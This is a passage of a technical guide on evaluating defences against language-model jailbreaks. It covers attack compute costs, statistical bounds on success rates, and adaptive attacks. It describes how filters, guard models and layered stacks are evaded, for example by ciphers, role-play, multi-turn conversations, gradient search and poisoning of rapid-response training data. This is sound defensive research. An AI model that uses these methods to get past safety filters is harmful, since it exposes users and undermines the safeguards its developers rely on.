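On Tulu3 RLVR, gradient search needs almost 20 times as much compute as templates to succeed on half the requests. An evaluator who ran only gradient search would greatly overestimate the compute an attack requires, because a sensible attacker would start with templates. Templates needed 52.4 TFLOPs at an earlier stage of the model's training, so the later stages roughly halved the compute needed to break it.

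Whether safety training seems to have worked on Qwen3-4B depends on the attack. After training, the success rate rose from 36% to 67% under gradient search but fell from 98% to 75% under model-guided search. Templates needed the least compute both before and after training, and the amount needed to reach 50% risk rose by only about 16%, so the training would barely hinder an attacker who could choose any of the three attacks.

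Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that gradient search did better on SafeRL because SafeRL's safety training used attacks in ordinary language, and gradient search finds strings unlike anything in that training. Another possible reason is that SafeRL more readily starts its answers with the fixed phrase that the search tries to force, which would make the search easier even if the model is no less safe in general. The search also ran for only ten steps, when 500 is usual, so "not reached" means only that it did not break half the requests in those ten steps.

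The absolute compute figures are less reliable than the comparisons. On the smallest model in the study, which has half a billion parameters, templates needed 8.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk. Generating ten replies with that model would take at most about 3 TFLOPs, so the judge, a much larger model, must account for most of the total. But the judge would need about 29 TFLOPs to read a single input of the stated length, at least 1,800 tokens. That is more than the reported total, so the input was probably shorter than stated. A human attacker can read the replies without a judge, which would make the compute advantage of templates over gradient search even larger.

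### Expected cost per success

A simpler measure divides the average budget spent on each request, $\bar b$, by the attack success rate. If an attacker tries $m$ requests, the total cost is $m\bar b$ and the number of successes is $m\cdot\text{ASR}$, so the cost per success is

$$\hat c=\frac{m\bar b}{m\cdot\text{ASR}}=\frac{\bar b}{\text{ASR}} .$$

The budget includes failed attempts. FAR.AI's averages of $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak have the same form. Miah and colleagues divide the cost on the defended system by the cost on the undefended one to find the factor by which the defence raises the cost of a successful attack.

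One test of the TRACE defence allowed up to ten single-message attempts per request. On the undefended Llama model, the attack used 3.5 attempts on average and succeeded on 90.8% of requests, or 3.9 attempts per success. With TRACE, it used 8.0 attempts on average and succeeded on 38.3%, or 20.9 per success. Each success took about 5.4 times as many attempts with the defence, although the average number of attempts per request only a little more than doubled.

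The ratio is unreliable when successes are rare. Miah and colleagues report that TRACE made the ICON attack 122 times as expensive, but this figure is based on a success rate of 1.7% (2 of 120 requests). A 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.9%. If the rate were 5.9% and spending were the same, the factor would be about 35.

The result also depends on when the tester gives up. Suppose half of all requests succeed on the first attempt and the other half never do. With a limit of one attempt per request, the tester averages 2 attempts per success. With a limit of ten the average is 11, and with a limit of 100 it is 101, although the defence is the same each time. An attacker who will settle for any success would try each request only once and average 2 attempts per success, while an attacker who needs one particular answer might never get it. Researchers should therefore state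 the limit and show how successes accumulate with each attempt.

### What zero successes can support

If every attempt fails, the cost per success is infinite, which cannot be right for a limited test. A more useful figure is the highest true success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. FAR.AI's lower bound on cost rests on the same calculation. Setting the chance of $n$ independent failures, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

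$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Attempts, all failed | Exact bound | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

A claim that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time therefore needs about 300 failures in a row. Ten attempts on each of 30 requests are not 300 independent trials if some requests are much harder than others, because repeated failures on one request give little information about the rest. Judge errors also weaken the bound. FAR.AI's scoring missed about 24% of real successes, and a judge with that miss rate raises the bound to $3/(0.76n)$, or about $3.9/n$.

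The bound applies only to further attacks drawn in the same way as the ones tested. Let $s(a)$ be the chance that attack $a$ succeeds, and let $D$ be the tester's process for choosing attacks. The test bounds the average, $\mathbb E_{a\sim D}[s(a)]$, but an attacker who optimises looks for the maximum, $\max_a s(a)$, which can be 1 even when the average is close to zero.

A four-digit combination lock works the same way. A tester who tries 300 random codes will probably fail every time and can correctly conclude that random codes open the lock less than 1% of the time. But a thief who can feel each wheel click into place needs at most 40 tries, ten for each wheel. An attacker who sees a system's scores or replies gets similar feedback.

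The same thing happened in the retest by Nasr and colleagues. AgentDojo's handwritten injection failed in all 80 scenarios against the undefended GPT-5 Mini agent, which puts an upper bound of about 3.7% on its success rate. The adaptive search, however, succeeded in 75% of those scenarios.

A tester can apply the same statistics to the search itself. If 20 independent runs of a search program all fail on one request, the program probably succeeds in fewer than 14% of runs on that request, but this bound does not apply to a better program.

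### Does a higher cost count as security?

Nasr and colleagues do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues take the opposite view, borrowing the idea of a work factor from classical security, where engineers judge a system by the effort needed to break it. On this view, a defence is good enough if breaking it takes enough effort to deter realistic attackers, even if it is not perfectly robust.

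Ehghaghi and colleagues also argue that the evaluations Nasr and colleagues overturned failed mainly because they did not fully account for costs. This seems mistaken, because the original tests used attacks that were not adapted to the defences, and counting the operations in those attacks would not have revealed the better ones. A measured cost, like a measured success rate, depends on which attacks were tried, and the true minimum cost may be much lower. The work-factor view therefore needs adaptive attacks as much as the stricter view does, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran none.

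Cryptographers can rely on attacks needing too much computation because each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the work of trying every key, while the user barely notices. Nobody has demonstrated a jailbreak defence with a setting that does the same. In the risk-compute study, gradient search took about one to three minutes per request on a single graphics processor, and the other attacks took 9 to 18 seconds. A twentyfold difference between times this short would not stop a determined attacker.

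The cost of an attack also depends on whether it can be reused. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and 10 cents to use. If only its finder uses it, and only once, that use costs about $10,000. If the finder posts it online and 10,000 people use it once each, the average cost per use is $1.10. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is therefore poor protection against it, unless the defender can detect and block it quickly. Cost is better protection when attackers must start again for every request or victim.

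The stricter view fits a defence published for others to install, a model with downloadable weights, and any harm so serious that even one success is unacceptable. In these cases attackers can search in private for as long as they like, or they have enough to gain to justify the expense. The work-factor view fits a company that runs a closed service and faces many attackers who each stand to gain little. The company can limit queries and ban accounts, so a defence that raises the number of attempts per success from 4 to 21 gives it more chances to detect an attack. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

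A researcher who claims only that a defence makes attacks take more effort should say so. The report should describe the adaptive attack found that took the least effort, give that effort with and without the defence, and state whether the result can be reused. Others can test a claim such as "With this defence, each success took 21 attempts instead of 4", and a company can compare the 21 attempts with the number it would allow before closing an account.

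## Presenting a defence against one known kind of attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested a filter that blocks improbable text on 100 harmful requests. The filter blocked all of them when the attacker added the same optimised string to each, but none when a search program surrounded each request with fluent sentences. Researchers who tested only the first attack could accurately report that the filter blocked every request.

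The filter is still worth having, because it takes little compute to run and many people copy attacks they find online. The only mistake would be to claim that it stops jailbreaks in general, when it has only been shown to stop strings of this kind.

### Wording the claim

Athalye and colleagues give the example of a claim that an image classifier is 90% accurate against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel when the attacker has full white-box access. Anyone with the classifier can test this claim by trying to refute it. In 2018 that was often difficult because only four of the nine defences they studied came with complete source code.

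A claim about a language model needs more detail, since there is no limit on pixel changes to mark off the attacks it covers. It should name the attack family, the target, the attacker's access and number of tries, the effect on harmless requests, and the attacks that the defence doesn't stop. Suppose some researchers have built a filter that detects requests written in cipher. They might write:

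> Our filter makes chatbots robust to jailbreaks, reducing attack success from 60% to 2%.

With the same (invented) results, they could write instead:

> Our filter blocks single-message requests written in cipher. With 20 tries per request, attack success on our test model fell from 60% to 2% for the three ciphers used in training, and to 9% for four others. An attack we designed to evade the filter succeeded 35% of the time. The filter blocks 0.3% of ordinary requests. It has no measurable effect on role-play attacks or on attacks spread over several messages.

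The longer version is more useful to a company choosing defences. The 9% is a fair guide to results when people try other public ciphers, and the 35% to results when somebody studies the filter. A company that already handles role-play well might install the filter, while a company looking for a single defence against everything would know that it needs something else. These limits belong in the abstract, next to the best figure, because other people will quote that figure.

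The researchers should also define the attack family before they test, based on how the attacks work. Cipher attacks work because the chatbot can decode text that its safeguards can't read, so the family includes Morse code, alphabets the attacker invents, and probably rare languages. If the researchers exclude rare languages only after the filter has failed on them, the claim becomes impossible to refute.

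A defence limited to one topic still has to withstand every attack family. An attacker who wants bomb instructions, for example, can use role-play, ciphers or a long conversation. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop a model from helping users make a bomb. Safety training, adversarial training and filters all proved inadequate. They built a classifier for this topic that did better than the existing defences in some respects, but they eventually broke it too.

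### What to compare it with

An evaluation of a partial defence needs to compare it with the undefended system, the simplest patch that might do the same job, the best existing defence, and each of its own components alone.

The simplest patch can be hard to beat. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model one successful example of each of six attack strategies and had it write text-matching rules to block them. The rules reduced the attack success rate more than fifteenfold on new attacks of the same types. A new classifier that achieves only a tenfold reduction on such attacks has not justified the extra resources it needs.

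Researchers should test the best existing defence against an attack adapted to it, at the same false-refusal rate as the new defence. Those who only want to claim that their method is cheaper or faster can say so, and the comparison then shows how much protection users would lose by choosing it over the existing defence.

Several defences from the 2018 conference show why researchers need to test each component alone. Their inventors had combined them with adversarial training, and the combinations appeared to work very well. For thermometer encoding, the inventors reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues attacked both versions with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination.

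Adversarial training without the encoding scores about 50% under such an attack, so adding the encoding made the classifier worse by about 20 percentage points. Compared with an undefended classifier, which scores about 0%, the combination might still look like a gain of 30 points. Athalye and colleagues explain that the inventors had generated the training examples with their own, fairly weak attack, so the network wasn't trained against strong attacks and didn't learn to resist them.

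PixelDefend cleans up each picture before classifying it. When Athalye and colleagues put it in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the combination was neither more nor less robust than that classifier alone.

The tester has to adapt the attack again for each of these comparisons, since the best attack on a combination of defences may work poorly on its parts. It also helps to try the attacks found for one version on all the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a defence that sends the model several copies of a prompt, each with random typing errors, and returns a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever is in the majority. On Llama-2, attacks succeeded 50% of the time with this defence and 15% without it. But when they sent the prompts optimised against the defence to the undefended model, 42% succeeded. Most of the difference therefore arose because the original search had not found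 the best attacks on the undefended model.

The number of prompts a defence blocks does not show how many successful attacks it prevents. In the same study, a detector that reads the model's internal states blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts on Llama-2 but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway.

### Three tests of scope

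To find out how far a defence's protection extends, researchers should test it on unseen members of the attack family, on variants made to evade it, and on other families.

To test a defence on unseen members of a known kind of attack, researchers should hold out whole types, such as a particular cipher, rather than a random selection of prompts. If the training and test sets both contain messages in the same cipher, a filter can do well by recognising that cipher. Peng and colleagues trained on a letter-shifting cipher and numerical character codes, then tested on Morse code. They also trained on harmful requests hidden in tables and computer programs, then tested on requests hidden in a paragraph for the model to complete.

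The best method was to retrain a small classifier that checks each prompt before the chatbot sees it. Given one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the known types and more than 15-fold on the variations. If attacks had succeeded 60% of the time before, those factors would lower the rate to 0.25% for known types and 4% for variations, so an attacker would succeed about 16 times as often by switching to a variation. The text-matching rules lost much more of their effect on the variations than the classifier did, so testing only the known types would have hidden much of the classifier's advantage.

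Peng and colleagues chose these variations in advance, and nobody designed them to get past the retrained classifier. An evasion test needs an attacker who knows how the finished defence works and keeps trying to get past it. Derya and Sunar had that knowledge when they got past JBShield by lowering only one of its two scores. A larger collection of ordinary jailbreaks might never have exposed this weakness, because the people who invented them had no reason to target one score.

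If a defence stops unseen attacks of the known kind but fails against attacks designed to evade it, its inventors can still claim that it stops people who reuse or slightly alter known attacks. If it also fails against unseen attacks of that kind, they should describe it as a patch for particular prompts.

Other families of attack need only a brief test, using a few strong attacks from each. Researchers presenting a partial defence don't claim that it stops these attacks, but they should check that it hasn't made them easier. For example, extra safety training on Qwen3-4B made model-guided search less successful but gradient search more successful. Athalye and colleagues also note that classifiers trained only on small changes to each pixel have limited robustness under other measures of distance.

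Testing a defence against another attack family can also show that it is much more specialised than it looked. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna-7B, an old open model, with and without a guard model that screens prompts and answers.

| Attack | No defence | With the guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Program that recombines stock sentences | 74% | 3% |
| Language model that rewrites its prompts after each reply | 22% | 19% |

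The guard made little difference to the rewriting attack, which failed in 81% of attempts with it and 78% without it, so the 81% gives little support to their conclusion that the guard is still useful against this attack. Their searches against a defence generally started from the prompts that had worked best on the undefended model, which may make the comparison slightly unfair to the guard. The rewriting attack tried only about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720, so a longer search would probably raise its success rate both with and without the guard.

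### Rapid response and patching

Peng and colleagues proposed that companies watch for new jailbreaks and block each one quickly, since no known defence stops them all in advance. They did not offer their classifier as a permanent defence.

Peng and colleagues tested a defence in which a language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of a newly found jailbreak, with different harmful requests, and the company retrains its classifier on these together with harmless prompts. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without the imitations and about 1.3% with them, averaged over known types and variations. For the training without imitations, Peng and colleagues repeated the original examples so that the training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples and not from longer training.

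Retraining barely increased the number of harmless requests the classifier refused. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of real conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. Someone repeating the experiment should measure false refusals on requests from another source.

Companies now use this approach. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system at the security company Sangfor that updates a small guard model whenever staff confirm a new threat. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, and passed it to human experts.

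They report detailed results for six of the threats. Three are jailbreak techniques and the others are harmful topics that the guard had not covered. The results are F1 scores, which fall when the guard misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones, and reach 100 when it does neither.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
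| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updates for earlier threats raised the score on a later threat by only 3 to 11 points, while the update made for that threat raised it by 11 to 74. The updates did protect against other attacks in the same family. Ming and colleagues tested each jailbreak technique with a published attack that they had not used in training, and the final guard scored between 92 and 97 on all three.

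Role-play is unusual because the original guard already caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. The update reduced the share of harmless prompts blocked to 1.7% and left detection almost unchanged, so a test that counted only attacks would have shown no improvement.

Each update produces a new defence, which needs its own tests. Sangfor's system releases an update only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A rule like this could let a score fall by 5 points at every update, so it would be safer to compare with the best earlier score as well. In practice, the guard still scored 96.2 on classical Chinese after all six updates, and its results on general safety benchmarks stayed about the same or improved. Ming and colleagues don't report an attack designed to evade the updated guard.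 Athalye and colleagues would require one, because they hold that the attacker should get to study the new version whenever a defence changes.

The speed of repair is only part of what determines how well patching protects people. If new jailbreaks appear at a rate $\lambda$ and each works for an average time $W$ before a patch blocks it, the average number that work at any moment is

$$L=\lambda W .$$

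Sangfor faced about one new threat every four days. If staff took a week to notice each threat and three days to fix it, an average of 2.5 threats would be open at any time. Cutting the repair to one day would lower the average only to two. If staff also noticed each threat within a day, the average would fall to 0.5.

Peng and colleagues argue that patching works best when attackers need many exchanges with a jailbroken model to do harm, or when people usually try a new jailbreak on mild requests first, since either gives the company time to react. If a single answer could cause a disaster, a patch the next day is too late. Their approach also assumes that the company can recognise harmful answers after sending them, because it can't patch a jailbreak that its monitoring misses.

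Some newer systems look for attacks before customers encounter them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new papers and collections of jailbreaks, for instance weekly or monthly, and adds them to its records, so it can learn only from published attacks. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a guard against a program that keeps inventing attacks, so the training is limited to attacks that program can generate. The guard caught 95.0% of harmful material on average across nine benchmarks.

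Automatic updates also create a weakness. According to *Rapid Poison*, attackers can insert false examples into the training data of a rapid-response system, making it block harmless messages or ignore certain jailbreaks. Partly for this reason, Sangfor has a person confirm each threat.

### Layered defences

Companies often run several partial defences together, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose one filter misses 10% of a set of attacks and another misses 20%. If they fail independently, both miss $0.10\times0.20=2\%$. If every attack that gets past the better filter also gets past the other, both miss 10%, and the second filter is useless. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$:

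$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two filters' failures. In this example it comes to $0.02+0.12\rho$, so a correlation of 0.25 raises the joint miss rate to 5%, and one of 0.5 raises it to 8%.

Two filters can have correlated failures even if they work in completely different ways, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose both filters catch every attack in the easy half, and on the hard half they miss 20% and 40%, independently. Their overall miss rates are 10% and 20%, so if their failures were fully independent, both would miss 2% of all attacks. Instead, both miss 8% of the hard half, which is 4% of all attacks.

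*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) measured how much combining defences helps in practice. It evaluated 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested the most promising defences alone and together on five of the attacks. PromptGuard reduced attack success by 54.0% on average, and WildGuard, a much larger filter, reduced it by 79.9%. If the two filters failed independently, using both would leave roughly 9% of the original successes, but 13.3% remained. The comparison is rough because the figures average over different attacks, but it suggests that the filters' failures overlapped and that adding the second filter still helped.

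Adding layers to a defence eventually gives too little extra protection to justify the loss in answer quality. When Luo and Han added a filter for improbable text to three other input filters, the reduction in attack success rose from 94.2% to 95.4%, while the loss in the quality of ordinary answers grew from 9.9% to 11.5%. Their most secure combination used six components and reduced attack success by 97.4%. It worked about as well on two newer small models, but it also made them refuse about 8% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, none of which they refused without it.

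These results are for attacks that had worked on undefended models. Luo and Han acknowledge that selecting attacks this way may miss those aimed at particular defences. The same caution applies to *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026), which found that nearly every jailbreak tested could be detected by at least one filter. That finding is a good reason not to judge a company's whole service by tests of the bare model. But a company that doesn't know which attack is coming would have to run all the filters and accept the false refusals of each.

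Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked complete stacks. They put up to seven layers around Vicuna-7B: two filters that inspect the text, two detectors that read the model's internal states, a safety prompt, the method that sends copies with typing errors, and the guard model. They also attacked each layer separately and counted the requests on which all the separate attacks succeeded. Someone might use this count to estimate a stack's strength without attacking the whole stack.

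| Stack | Estimate from separate attacks | Attack on the whole stack | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both internal-state detectors | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Neither of these pairs did better than its stronger layer alone, nor did two other tested pairs. Six layers together gained 8 percentage points over the strongest one, while the estimated gain was 18. With all seven layers, the guard model provided almost all the protection, at least against this attack.

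Alotaibi and Ahmed think the estimates were too optimistic because the layers interfere with one another. Luck in the search may explain much of the gap. Each search succeeded on about 74% of requests against the undefended model, and the results of two searches had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both would succeed on about 67% of requests even with no defence. Requiring several separate attacks to succeed therefore counts the attacker's bad luck as protection. Under either explanation, measuring a stack's strength requires attacking the stack itself.

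When the researchers tested each of the seven layers alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had refused. Luck can't explain the increase, because the researchers used the same prompts each time. On a second collection of harmless prompts, the stack refused 398 out of 400.

The two studies reach different conclusions about layering, partly because Luo and Han combined several capable guard models, whereas most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's layers stopped almost nothing by themselves. Also, only Alotaibi and Ahmed adapted their attacks to the defences. Nobody has yet tested Luo and Han's recommended combinations against adaptive attacks, so the 97.4% is best read as a result for known attacks. Athalye and colleagues remark that combined defences for image classifiers were usually not much stronger than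 their strongest part.

### Is a partial defence worth publishing?

Rando complains that jailbreak research has become whack-a-mole. A company patches an attack, somebody changes the attack slightly and publishes the result, and nobody learns anything, because everyone already knew that the patch left the underlying weakness in place. Rando contrasts this with research on buffer overflows, in which an attacker takes control of a program by writing more data than it has room for. After the classic article on the technique, the important work found new ways to exploit overflows, such as redirecting a program to code already on the machine, and researchers didn't write hundreds of papers about further overflows.

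Some of Rando's colleagues replied that even incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but still prefers that people work on more promising problems where they can.

The opinion essay *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)* argues that reviewers hold defences to a higher standard than attacks. An attack paper has to break only one system, while reviewers of a defence that blocks 95% of attacks ask about the remaining 5%. The essay reports that several researchers have given up working on defences for this reason, though its evidence is only a handful of conversations. It argues that a defence which stops 60% of known attacks, with an explanation of why it fails on the rest, is more useful than one that scores 95% on a narrow benchmark. The concern about reviewing is reasonable. *Adversarial ML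 Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes slow progress over a decade even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, so reviewers who insisted on a complete solution to jailbreaks would have almost nothing to accept.

Both sides could accept a partial defence with a precise claim, and such a claim also helps researchers decide which follow-up attacks are worth publishing. If the inventors of the cipher filter claim only that it stops the three ciphers they trained on, researchers learn nothing new from an attack that uses a fourth. The same attack would be worth publishing if the inventors had claimed that the filter stops ciphers in general, because it would refute that claim.

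## Checking a finished evaluation: a worked example

Suppose a team has built a filter that reads each message to a chatbot and blocks the ones that look like jailbreaks. They report in their abstract that the filter cuts attack success to 1% on a public list of 500 prompts. This example is invented, but real evaluations have had the same problems.

The abstract shows that 5 of the 500 prompts produced a harmful answer with the filter in place, assuming the team scored the answers correctly. The reader can't yet tell whether the filter affected that number.

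### The undefended model

An appendix shows that the same chatbot without the filter gave harmful answers to 25 of the prompts, or 5%. The chatbot therefore resisted the other 475 by itself, perhaps because its developer had trained it on the list. The filter reduced the number of harmful answers by 20.

That drop is too large to be luck, so the reader can conclude that the filter stops most of the public prompts that still work on this chatbot. But even a perfect filter could have improved the result on this list by only five percentage points. Reading the 25 prompts would also help, because if 20 of them use the same trick, the filter may recognise only that trick.

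The 5% and the 1% are at least comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates: the rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. The team met the first condition by using the same prompts, model, judge and number of tries both times. Comparing their 1% with a rival filter's result from a paper that allowed 50 tries per prompt would not meet it. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this mistake to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

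### The adaptive attack

A reviewer asks for an adaptive attack. The team writes a search program that uses the filter's verdicts to revise its prompts, then runs it on 200 harmful goals. The attack succeeds on 120 goals (60%) without the filter and 110 (55%) with it.

The 1% therefore applies only to people who copy prompts from the list. An attacker who adapts will succeed on at least 55% of goals like these.

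It is less clear whether the filter helps at all against such an attacker. If the team had used a different set of 200 goals for each test, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +15 percentage points. But they used the same goals both times, so comparing the results for each goal could show whether the filter helps. Here are two sets of results that would both give 60% and 55%.

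| Broken both times | Only without the filter | Only with the filter | Never broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 70 | 50 | 40 | 40 |

In the first row, the outcome changed for 20 goals, and the filter did better on 15 of them. If the filter made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the filter probably helps a little. In the second row, the split is 50 to 40, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. The team published only the two percentages, so the reader can conclude that the benefit is small and may be zero.

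### Queries and harmless requests

The search used an average of 20 queries per goal without the filter and 40 with it, including the goals on which it failed. Dividing by the success rates gives the cost per success:

$$\frac{20}{0.60}\approx 33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{40}{0.55}\approx 73 .$$

Each success therefore takes about 2.2 times as many queries with the filter, so the filter slows this particular search. That might help a company that closes accounts after a few dozen suspicious messages, but it would hardly help someone who publishes the model and filter for download.

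MELON, one of the real defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, had a similar effect on the GPT-5 Mini agent. It barely lowered the success rate of the adaptive search, but raised the median number of queries in successful searches from 58 to 110. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with MELON (66%, down from 72%).

The invented filter has a similar drawback. Out of 1,000 harmless requests, the chatbot refused 5 without the filter and 40 with it, so false refusals rose from 0.5% to 4%. But the filter must also detect some attacks, because random refusals alone can't explain why attacks became slower. If it blocked an extra 3.5% of messages at random, an attacker could resend them and would need only about 4% more queries.

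If harmless requests outnumber prompts copied from the public list by 1,000 to 1, the filter refuses about 875 more harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevents. A company might accept this for requests about biological weapons, but probably not for requests about insults.

The team could defend this claim:

> On our test chatbot, the filter reduced the success rate of 500 public jailbreak prompts from 5% to 1%. An adaptive search succeeded on 55% of 200 goals with the filter and 60% without it, a difference that may be due to chance. With the filter, each success took about 73 queries instead of 33, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.5% to 4%.

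### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues' *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes a checklist for evaluations. Each item would have exposed the flaw in at least one real evaluation they knew of. They wrote the checklist mainly for image classifiers, but most of it applies to language models with some changes.

| Item in 2019 | Equivalent for a language model |
|---|---|
| State a precise threat model | The same, including the number of tries and messages and what feedback the attacker gets |
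| Run adaptive attacks on the complete defence | The same; the attack must pass the filter and also get a harmful answer |
| Report accuracy without an attack, and plot the trade-off if the defence rejects inputs | Report false refusals and ordinary performance at several filter settings |
| Check that many-step attacks beat single-step ones | Check that a search beats its own first attempt |
| Plot success against the size of the permitted change | Plot success against the number of queries |
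| Double the number of steps to see whether success rises | Double the number of queries |
| Compare attacks on each input | Compare them on each goal |
| Use varied attacks, including some without gradients | Add human attackers and conversations |
| Transfer attacks from a similar model | Try prompts that worked on the undefended model |
| Allow for randomness in the defence | Allow for randomness in the model's replies too |
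| Remove parts of the defence and attack what remains | The same |
| Test a new attack on a system known to be weak | The same |
| Compare with earlier defences at their true strength | The same |
| Test general-purpose defences more broadly, for example with rotated images | Try other languages, file types and topics |
| Use proofs where possible | Rarely possible, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer |

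The item on earlier defences is easy to get wrong. If a paper reports 99% accuracy for its defence and a later attack reduces this to 80%, a new paper should use 80% as the baseline. Similarly, a comparison with Circuit Breakers should use its results under later attacks, which were far worse than those first reported.

Testers can check an attack on an image classifier by removing the limit on its changes to the image, since it should then always succeed. This test has no direct equivalent for language models, because no known number of queries guarantees that an attack will succeed against every model. The nearest substitute is to switch the defence off and check that the attack then works. If it still fails, the tester has learned nothing about the defence.

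Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could pass every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not pass them all. For this reason, the first item is a warning against following the list mindlessly. A reviewer can use the list to find questions to ask, but shouldn't judge an evaluation by the number of items it passes.

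### What language models add

**Judges.** Jailbreak tests, unlike tests of image classifiers, need a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task found 97% of the real successes, and people confirmed 84% of the successes it reported. Three general chat models found only 6% to 65% of the real successes, though people confirmed 81% to 94% of those they reported.

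The paper recommends publishing both figures, correcting the success rate for false positives, and testing whether an attacker can fool the judge. Correcting only for false positives would leave the rate too low when judges miss so many successes.

A judge can also be too similar to the defence. *Position* gives the example of an output filter that works like the judge. The filter blocks the replies that the judge would have counted as harmful, so the measured success rate is close to zero, but harmful replies that both miss still reach the user.

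*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting, for each goal, several replies that the judge marks as harmful, not just the first. Reading the replies also helps. In tests of StruQ, the attacking program used by Nasr and colleagues learned to repeat a phrase many times because the model would then echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence.

The invented filter reads one message at a time, so an attacker could spread a request over several harmless-looking messages. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that such conversations exposed weaknesses that single messages missed, and that attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns rose. A fair comparison of conversational attacks has to hold several things constant. *MT-JailBench* (2026) gave five attacks the same limits on turns, retries and messages to the target, but their success rates still depended heavily on the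 judge, because judges disagreed about when partial progress counted as success.

A report should state how many human testers took part, how long they spent, what the organisers paid them for, and what they knew about the defence. Nasr and colleagues offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, which gave testers a reason to keep working after their first success. The automatic scoring sometimes failed, so human judges settled appeals. The researchers advise AI companies to give testers full details of any defence.

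**Changing models.** *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences. It found that 53 (73.6%) did not identify the exact model, and none of the 53 discussed the problem.

They also ran 1,000 attacks on each of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, trying to extract a secret from its instructions. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version and 16.11% on the other. If a team had tested the more vulnerable version without a filter and the other version with a useless filter, they would have reported that the filter cut attack success by 71%.

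The same thing can happen with open models. One distributor's copies of CodeLlama-7B leaked the secret 19% of the time at full precision and 58% to 70% of the time at lower precision. Another distributor's copies showed a large increase only at the two lowest precisions. Evertz and colleagues therefore ask authors to report the exact model version and precision.

### What to release

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that retested defences for every ten that proposed them. Retesting is much easier when the original team releases its work. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the nine defences from the 2018 conference as they did evaluating the security of the rebuilt versions.

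The code should include installation instructions and a single command that runs the whole defence on one input. Researchers often release code built to run large experiments quickly, but an attacker first needs code that is simple and correct. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al.) found that tidy code also helps automated attackers.

The released weights should be the ones used in the paper, because a retrained copy may behave differently. If a company can't release them, it can give researchers an interface to the defended system, ideally one that keeps the version fixed and lets them switch the defence off.

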